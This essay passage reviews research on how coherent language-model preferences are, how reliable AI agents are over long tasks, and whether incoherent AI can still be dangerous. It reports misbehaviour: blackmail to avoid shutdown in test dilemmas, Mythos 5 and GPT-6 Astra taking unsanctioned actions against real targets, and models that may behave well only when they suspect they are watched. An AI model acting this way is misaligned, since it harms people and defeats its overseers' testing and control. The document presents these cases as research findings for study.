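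Consulting other models worked better. Whenever a model's intermediate and final answers disagreed, which happened on about 17 per cent of questions, the question went to three other models that hadn't seen either answer. This beat the original model's full reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons, by about three percentage points on average. Part of the gain may have come from using stronger models, since the original models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters and one of the three others had 70 billion. A panel can correct only the errors that its members don't share, so it would have been little use on the puzzle that 15 of 18 models failed.

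## Whether larger language models have more consistent preferences

Researchers who study a model's preferences can only test their coherence, meaning whether the model's choices are consistent with one another. If a model prefers a pet parrot to a law that lets AIs own property, for example, nobody can mark that choice right or wrong.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so a program selected the pairs that seemed most informative.

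They then fitted a utility scale with noise to each model's choices. Every outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ². The model behaves as if it draws a utility for each of the two outcomes from a bell curve and picks the higher. Its chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent.

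The more capable a model was, as measured by its MMLU score, the better such a scale predicted its choices. More capable models were also more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences. A model choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time.

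Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of expected utility maximisation. More capable models valued lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the probability-weighted average of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have already emerged in AI and that developers need to learn to control them.

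### Option order

Language models often favour an option because of its position. In one experiment in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models chose among four meaningless labels shown in changing orders. Grok 3 picked whichever label came first all 50 times.

Mazeika and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of the options. They reasoned that human and model judgements both vary with framing, so a probability describes them better than a fixed choice. Combining the answers stops position from distorting the ranking, but it can hide an inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so it will appear indifferent on the fitted scale even though it reversed its choice on every pair when the order changed.

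*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what such pooling can hide. The researchers gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories, each about someone violating a moral principle such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. Each model judged these pairs using six groups of stories, from more to less severe, in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of collecting repeated answers.

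In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely choice on all 21 pairs. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking in about one set in 416. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the contradictions in it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of stories, Grok rated physical harm the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second-least bad in the other. A model that always chose the first story could produce a ranking without contradictions if the principles always appeared in the same sequence. Reversing the order of the stories would then reverse its ranking.

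When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets it came from. Some differences between sets may be reasonable, because each group contained different stories, but changes that come only from the order are harder to defend. Someone who asks a model for advice sees one order, so the averaged ranking may be a poor guide to the answer they will get.

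### A ranking without a scale

Even without order effects, a model's choices can fit a ranking but not a utility scale. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent of the time, and A over C 60 per cent of the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts all of its majority choices. Mazeika and colleagues scored their fitted scales on whether the scales predicted the majority choice, so this model could get a perfect score.

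But no single noisy scale can produce these percentages. If A is above B and B is above C, then A's lead over C is larger than either of the other leads, so A should beat C more easily. Strong stochastic transitivity captures this idea by requiring A to beat C at least as often as the stronger of the other two rates, which here means at least 80 per cent, not 60. This is still true if some outcomes have more noise than others, as in Mazeika and colleagues' model. A's lead over C is the sum of the other two leads, but the noise in comparing A with C is less than the sum of the noise in the other two comparisons, so their formula still gives A at least an 80 per cent chance against C.

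The model's individual choices can also form cycles, even though its majority choices don't. If someone asks about each pair once, the chance of a cycle in one direction or the other is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28,

slightly worse than for the coin-tosser. A report of few cycles therefore means more if it counts individual choices.

The percentages fit a mixture of rankings. Suppose that for each question the model uses the ranking ABC (best first) with a probability of 60 per cent, BCA with 20 per cent, and CAB with 20 per cent. A then beats B 80 per cent of the time (under ABC and CAB), B beats C 80 per cent of the time (under ABC and BCA), and A beats C 60 per cent of the time (under ABC only).

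Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that real models behave like this. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from each of four lists of 50 items. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented the pairs in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

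Every model tested showed significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity on every list, even within a single wording and order. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These majority choices form an outright cycle.

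However, the test assumes that every item is equally noisy. If C's utility is much noisier than the others, a single scale of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used can produce rates of 90 per cent for A over B, 54 per cent for B over C, and 72 per cent for A over C. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 90 per cent for A over C. So some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found might be compatible with a single scale, though the cycle is not.

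The violations can also come from confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgements of city size fitted a mixture of several rankings. The main one put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, but two others, which together accounted for 41 per cent of the model's choices, put it third. About 14 per cent of the triples that included Denver broke the rule, compared with 6 per cent of all triples.

A mixture of rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and list, the choices failed the test even though the fitted mixture gave nearly all the weight to one ranking, so a mixture can't explain those failures.

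Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. In any mixture, if A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, rankings with at least 60 per cent of the weight must place A above B and B above C, so A must beat C at least 60 per cent of the time. The example above just meets this condition and would fail it at 59 per cent. With seven principles there are many such conditions, so a small deviation on one pair may be enough to make a whole set fail.

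### Adding a worse option

Economists also expect a consistent chooser to ignore irrelevant options. Someone who prefers salmon to steak shouldn't switch to steak because the waiter mentions a soup they like less than either. This principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested it along with five other axioms. They asked 12 models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Ten models scored above 0.96 out of 1 for what the study calls completeness, but this means only that they answered with one of the labels on offer, so they could still have had preferential gaps. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, and every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever there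 was one.

The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was inferior to both of the others. If this changes the odds between the original two by a factor of *k*, the score is

2 / (1 + *k*),

so a threefold change scores 0.5. The models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

This score penalises strong preferences. If a model's chance of choosing the first investment falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the odds change about tenfold and the model scores 0.18, although it still chooses that investment almost every time. A model that moves from 50 to 55 per cent scores 0.90. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average score and the weakest response to differences between investments, while Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average score and the strongest response. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences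 isn't.

Position also affected these choices. When both investments were identical, most models put nearly all the probability on one label. In 11 of the 12 models, the score for treating identical options equally was even lower than the score for ignoring the inferior option. This bias does no harm when the investments are identical, but it could decide a close choice.

### Ranking an outcome and working for it

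A model can rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. The risk argument depends on models pursuing goals, so it matters whether these preferences affect what models do when nobody is asking them to choose.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to use models' preferences as rewards. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted new choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and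 from the bottom third in the other.

Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which had been written for the preferred outcome. Leaving out ties, they chose that piece 51.2 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty range of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could write better, and the judges noticed when they did. Adding a plea for effort to the prompt raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2 per cent. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no cause attached. So the models responded to some consequences, but not to the ones they should have cared about according to their own rankings.

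This result counts against treating a coherent ranking as evidence of a goal that the model will work towards. The preferences could still be real. A conscientious translator might care a great deal which charity receives the fee and still translate every document equally well.

Preferences may show up more in what a model agrees to do than in how well it does it. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. There may be exceptions, since *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it.

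In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models had to start the task they chose. When offered a longer and a shorter version of the same job, they generally chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Training rewards models for doing tedious work, so developers seem unlikely to have made them prefer less of it on purpose. The experiment didn't test whether a model would overcome obstacles to get the work it preferred.

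### Guessing what a person would pay

A model's own preferences can be consistent even if its estimates of someone else's are not. A father may know exactly which films he likes and still guess inconsistently about which ones his daughter likes.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel, and asked about the person's preferences in two ways. Suppose two flights cost $250 and $280, and a model says the person would pay up to $300 for the first and $380 for the second. The first flight is worth $50 more than it costs and the second is worth $100 more, so the price of the second could rise by $50 before the person had no preference between them. Ford and colleagues also asked the model directly how much that price could rise.

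Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different answers in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons. In 2 to 13 per cent, they clearly favoured opposite offers. Even the set of values that best fit the models' answers was off by an average of 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

This is a stricter test than checking for cycles, because both the ranking and the dollar amounts have to agree. It matters for anyone who wants an AI to shop or negotiate for them, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI has coherent preferences of its own.

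### Size, capability and reasoning

Most of the 2026 studies don't show whether larger models have more coherent preferences. Chawla, Wasson, Buchanan, Zhou, Ford and their colleagues all tested several models, but none tested for a trend with size. In Buchanan and Foster's scores, the larger Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 models were slightly more transitive than smaller models of the same generation, but their choice odds changed more when an inferior option was added. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Chawla and colleagues found almost no correlation between the moral rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, but those models differ in generation as well as size.

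Wang and colleagues looked for a trend across 20 models from ten companies, using an index of general capability. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones produced fewer preference cycles (correlation −0.67). This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with newer models and choices that had consequences.

Position bias accounts for some of the trend, however. Wang and colleagues put each pair in a random order, so a model that always picked the first option would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random. When they left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance because only 13 models remained.

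Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they consider preferences with cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how consistently models choose. But if weaker models produce cycles mainly because they keep picking the first option, the trend is weaker evidence of whether stronger models have acquired values. The more capable models are also mostly newer, and more of them reason before they answer, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of size.

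Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim about size most directly, in *Incoherent Values?*. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that would rather protect a small wetland than receive a painting should also choose to protect a larger wetland over receiving the same painting.

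Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* study and used an AI model to write better and worse versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 "ladders" of seven versions each. They had models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. For each ladder and comparison outcome, a model passed if it chose each version at least as often as every worse version.

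The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed 80.1 per cent of the time. The failures weren't due to confusion about which version was better, because models picked the better of two versions about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one did best:

| GPT-5.4 version | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
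|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may explain Mini's score. They add that this practice makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The ladder test can be both too strict and too lenient. A model fails if its rate of choosing the wetland falls from 90 to 85 per cent as the wetland gets bigger, even though it still prefers the wetland and its preferences contain no cycle. The high failure rate is therefore compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues reported. But a model that always chooses the painting, however large the wetland, passes. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from one version of an option to the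 next, which may have raised its score. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's pass rate but made clear upward trends less common, so part of that gain may also come from choices that hardly changed as the options improved.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across model families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, even the small model Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly as someone maximising expected winnings would.

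That last result could reflect arithmetic more than values. A model offered either $5 or a 10 per cent chance of $100 can work out that the gamble is worth $10 on average and choose it without having any lasting preference for money.

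## Whether capable AI agents stay consistent across wordings, tasks and long runs

A model can choose between two short descriptions in one step, but an AI agent may need hundreds of steps to repair a program or rebook a flight, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Different users will also word the same request differently. The agent's coherence depends on what it does in these conditions as well as on what it says it prefers.

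### Rewording and repeating a task

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained language models had become harder to rely on in one respect. They answered more questions correctly than earlier models and were less sensitive to wording overall. But they still failed some questions that people find easy, and they often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have declined to answer. Users therefore couldn't find a range of easy questions on which they could safely trust the model. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, but the same question about reliability applies to agents.

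*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and working with files. They also handled 26 customer-service requests from the τ-bench benchmark, in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings for a simulated airline. Each agent attempted every task five times, and also attempted it in five different wordings.

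Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The reliability score averages how similar repeated runs are, how well the agent copes with rewording and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence predicts success.

Success itself often varied from run to run. If an agent completes a task on a share *p* of its runs, its consistency score for that task is

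(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that repeats a task scores 1 for consistency if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. No model scored well, even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for every model that allowed it. The remaining randomness comes from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

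Like error-incoherence, however, this score can get worse when an agent gets better. Imagine an agent that always completes 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 60. Its accuracy is 40 per cent and its consistency is perfect. A newer agent also completes the first 40 every time, and completes each of the other 60 on four runs out of five. It has an accuracy of 88 per cent, but its consistency score is

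(40 × 1 + 60 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.62.

An agent can therefore become more useful even if its consistency score stays flat. But a flat score does mean that there are still many tasks the agent can do, but not reliably.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs diverge more. The same arithmetic may also help explain the result, because a small model that fails the same tasks every time would score well on consistency.

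The order of agents' actions also varied from run to run, though the kinds of action stayed much the same. This variation can make their work hard to audit, but it's weak evidence against goal-directedness, since someone determined to catch the 8.15 train may walk to the station one day and cycle the next.

Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random or changed the data format. Some did much worse when requests were reworded, and the newest models were only modestly better at this. The measure, accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals and capped at 1, may understate agents' sensitivity to wording because it drops only when total accuracy drops. An agent that fails ten tasks it completed under the original wording, and completes ten it had failed, gets a perfect score even though its results changed on 20 tasks.

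Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at recognising which tasks they completed. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence after every task and completes 70 out of 100 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 it failed. Recent models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks. They have not improved noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

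Recent models also broke far fewer explicit rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Rabanser and colleagues think rule-following and calibration improved because developers trained for them. If they are right, the lack of progress on consistency may partly reflect developers' priorities so far, and consistency could improve once customers demand more dependable agents.

### How small errors add up

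Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *pᵗ*.

| Success per step | Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Cutting an agent's error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress that looks slow on short tests can let agents complete much longer tasks.

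The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

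All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went considerably more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, and greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since every model was given all the facts.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the new number properly to its previous total, right or wrong. To find out why, they edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors they put into the record, the more errors the models went on to make, and increasing model size did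 not reduce this effect.

A language model is more likely to make mistakes when the text it is continuing contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The model has learned to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a long list of wrong totals is another wrong total. This is a form of consistency, because the model keeps acting like an assistant that can't add. Sinha and colleagues connect the effect to studies in which larger models' personalities shifted more during long conversations.

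Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that did this were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history with no errors. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the text. Or they may have ignored the history. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason. The difference matters for longer projects because an agent that has to build on its earlier work can't ignore it.

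The best models of 2025 could already complete long runs of this task. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now several generations old.

### What longer tasks show about coherence

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models on software tasks was doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. Growth later sped up to about tenfold a year. METR publishes updated measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now using a larger set of tasks.

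An agent could complete longer tasks simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Halving its error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can manage, even if it has become no better at keeping to its goal.

But in real work one mistake rarely ruins the job. A programmer's first repair often breaks something else, and the job gets finished only because the programmer notices. If an agent slips on 1 per cent of its steps but detects and repairs nine slips out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of its steps do lasting damage. It can then run for about 693 steps, instead of 69, before its chance of avoiding lasting damage falls to half. Making these repairs requires goal-directedness, because the agent has to compare the state of the work with its goal and correct the difference.

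An agent's time horizon doesn't show whether it makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them. But nobody programs for a whole day without making mistakes, so a model that can finish a day's programming must be correcting many of its own. Longer horizons are therefore evidence of goal-directedness as well as accuracy, but only within a task, where the goal is given and there is seldom a competing one.

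Early agents often failed on long runs. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, models ran a simulated vending-machine business for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Each job was easy, and some runs made good profits. But every model had runs that collapsed, for instance after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

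A determined agent would do roughly the same if it believed someone was stealing from its account, even though the behavior looks like madness. The belief was wrong, and the model never went back to check it. Leading models soon did much better. In a successor test that Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, released in late 2025, they kept the business going for a simulated year and ended with several times their starting $500.

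Another failure is goal drift, in which an agent gradually abandons the goal it was given. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for it by instructing agents to pursue one goal and then pressuring them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. But every model drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, much as in self-conditioning.

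An agent that drifted badly from its goal couldn't finish long tasks. Current models can finish longer tasks than earlier ones, which suggests that drift has become rarer when nothing competes with the assigned goal. This is much weaker evidence about how agents behave under the kind of pressure that Arike and colleagues applied.

### Whether a trained character carries over

An agent that keeps its goal through a long task may still behave by different standards in the next one. In 2025 Anthropic published tests using fictional dilemmas in which a model with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Models from several companies sometimes used such means.

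*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's misbehavior as an agent mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When it had to act as an agent in what looked like the start of a dramatic story, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from text before that training, including science fiction about untrustworthy AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behavior depended partly on the name.

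Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted this kind of temptation, but the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1 per cent.

They then trained the model on examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. This worked as well as the best earlier training with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a separate audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should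 act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

Direct training could also give a false impression of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The blackmail test alone would not have shown this difference.

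Some training improved behaviour in tests that resembled it even less. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them written to address blackmail. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Such gains also lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training targeted harmlessness.

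But the models didn't fully adopt the new character. They answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and Opus 4.5 still did. A model may have learned a great deal about how Claude behaves without fully treating it as a description of itself.

It's also hard to predict what a model will carry over from training to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they were first trained on different documents about their intended character. If a developer trains a model to recommend trains over planes, for example, it may learn to prefer either low emissions or low cost. Nobody can tell which until the model has to choose between options like a cheap diesel coach and an expensive electric taxi. The model could apply either preference consistently, but only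 one would be what the developer intended.

Fixes for well-understood faults seem to generalize better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten faults, which makes fixing them easier than training a character that holds steady in situations nobody has anticipated.

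Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less hopeful account from inside Anthropic. In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training stays narrow. Their successes came mainly from experiments on older and smaller models, and they warn that their tests cover a limited set of misbehaviour. Newer Claude models carry their training into more situations than Claude 4 did, but Anthropic still can't rely on them to do so.

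### When a model acts against its own judgement

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a more troubling inconsistency in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, on the open internet and with some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though no harm resulted.

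Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise didn't make it less likely to act. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was particularly pronounced in Mythos 5.

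Drivers who text at the wheel often sincerely believe that it's dangerous. They don't need a better understanding of road safety. Mythos 5 could likewise recognise the harm in what it does, so greater capability wouldn't obviously close the gap between its judgement and its behaviour.

The model's reasoning during the exercise was also lopsided. It often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it reviewed separate incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. If these were random slips, the model should sometimes have made the opposite mistake and stopped because it took a simulation for the real world. (An investigation that starts from incidents would rarely come across such cases,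 so they may be more common than they appear.)

Errors that consistently favour the task are closer to bias than to variance. Mythos 5 was incoherent in that its actions contradicted its stated judgement, but it was too coherent in how it kept pursuing the exercise and found reasons to set aside whatever stood in the way.

A milder interpretation is that the two answers came from different situations. Asking a model whether an act is harmful makes ethics the subject, and the model has no half-finished task to protect. It may apply its values when a question calls for them and neglect them when it's working on a task. This would fit Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Claude 4's good behaviour in conversation didn't fully carry over to work with tools. On either interpretation, a developer can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do.

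The trend across model generations differs between companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Newer Claude models, by contrast, overstepped less often than Mythos 5 when AISI replayed the July exercise.

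However, those newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested. Their better record could mean that their values now guide more of their work, or only that they behave well when they suspect they are being watched. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows the situation isn't real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and a model's written reasoning may become less useful for interpreting it. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

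## Whether a mind must be coherent to be dangerous

In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5's actions contradicted its stated judgement, but they were no safer for the people it targeted. An AI can evidently be dangerous while lacking this kind of coherence. So even if the hot mess theory is right about coherence, it gives little reason to worry less about risk.

### Capability times coherence

Sohl-Dickstein suggested in his 2023 post how this might happen. The capability that an agent actually brings to bear on its objectives is roughly

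effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently.

If an AI's total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3, its effective capability rises from 8 to 30, so it is almost four times as effective despite being much messier. It would be less effective than it was at the start only if the fraction fell below 0.08.

A commenter on the post thought that the classic arguments for AI risk still work if one replaces "intelligence" with "intelligence times coherence". In the commenter's view, developers select for this combination because customers pay for finished work. The commenter was already planning for AI about as messy as people, at least at first.

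Nobody can yet put numbers into the formula. Total capability would need a scale on which 100 means ten times as much as 10, and test scores don't provide one. The coherence fraction is even harder to measure, because an agent that loses track of a task usually fails it. Its score already reflects its incoherence, so multiplying that score by the fraction would count the same weakness twice. Gwern raised this problem and asked whether measuring the fraction would require building a perfectly coherent version of the agent for comparison. He added that if anyone could build one, the agent would have every reason to replace itself with it.

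A rough substitute might be to compare how many projects an agent finishes alone with how many it finishes when someone keeps reminding it of the goal. If it completes 30 out of 100 long projects alone and 60 with reminders, the fraction is at most about a half. Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring effective capability directly, which would be more useful for judging risk but would make the formula unnecessary.

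The formula also counts incoherent effort as zero, as if it affected no one. An AI with 100 units of capability that applies 30 of them coherently may do a lot of damage with the other 70.

### How a messy agent can win

Gwern thought Sohl-Dickstein's argument relied on the false premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it's the more coherent of the two. People kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, no matter how coherent the amoebas are. Raters in the 2023 survey put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet they have to obey the laws it passes. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of Sohl-Dickstein's post.

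But Sohl-Dickstein never stated that premise. He argued that one particular catastrophe, in which a superhuman AI relentlessly pursues the wrong goal, was unlikely. According to Jakub, Sohl-Dickstein has also said that losing control of a collection of hot messes is worryingly plausible.

The amoeba example also relies on an enormous gap in power. Amoebas can't switch people off or notice what they are planning. When the gap is smaller, coherence could decide the outcome. By the formula, an opponent with a capability of 20 and a fraction of 0.9 has an effective capability of 18. It would lose to an AI with a capability of 100 and a fraction of 0.3, whose effective capability is 30, but beat an AI with a capability of 50 and a fraction of 0.3, whose effective capability is 15.

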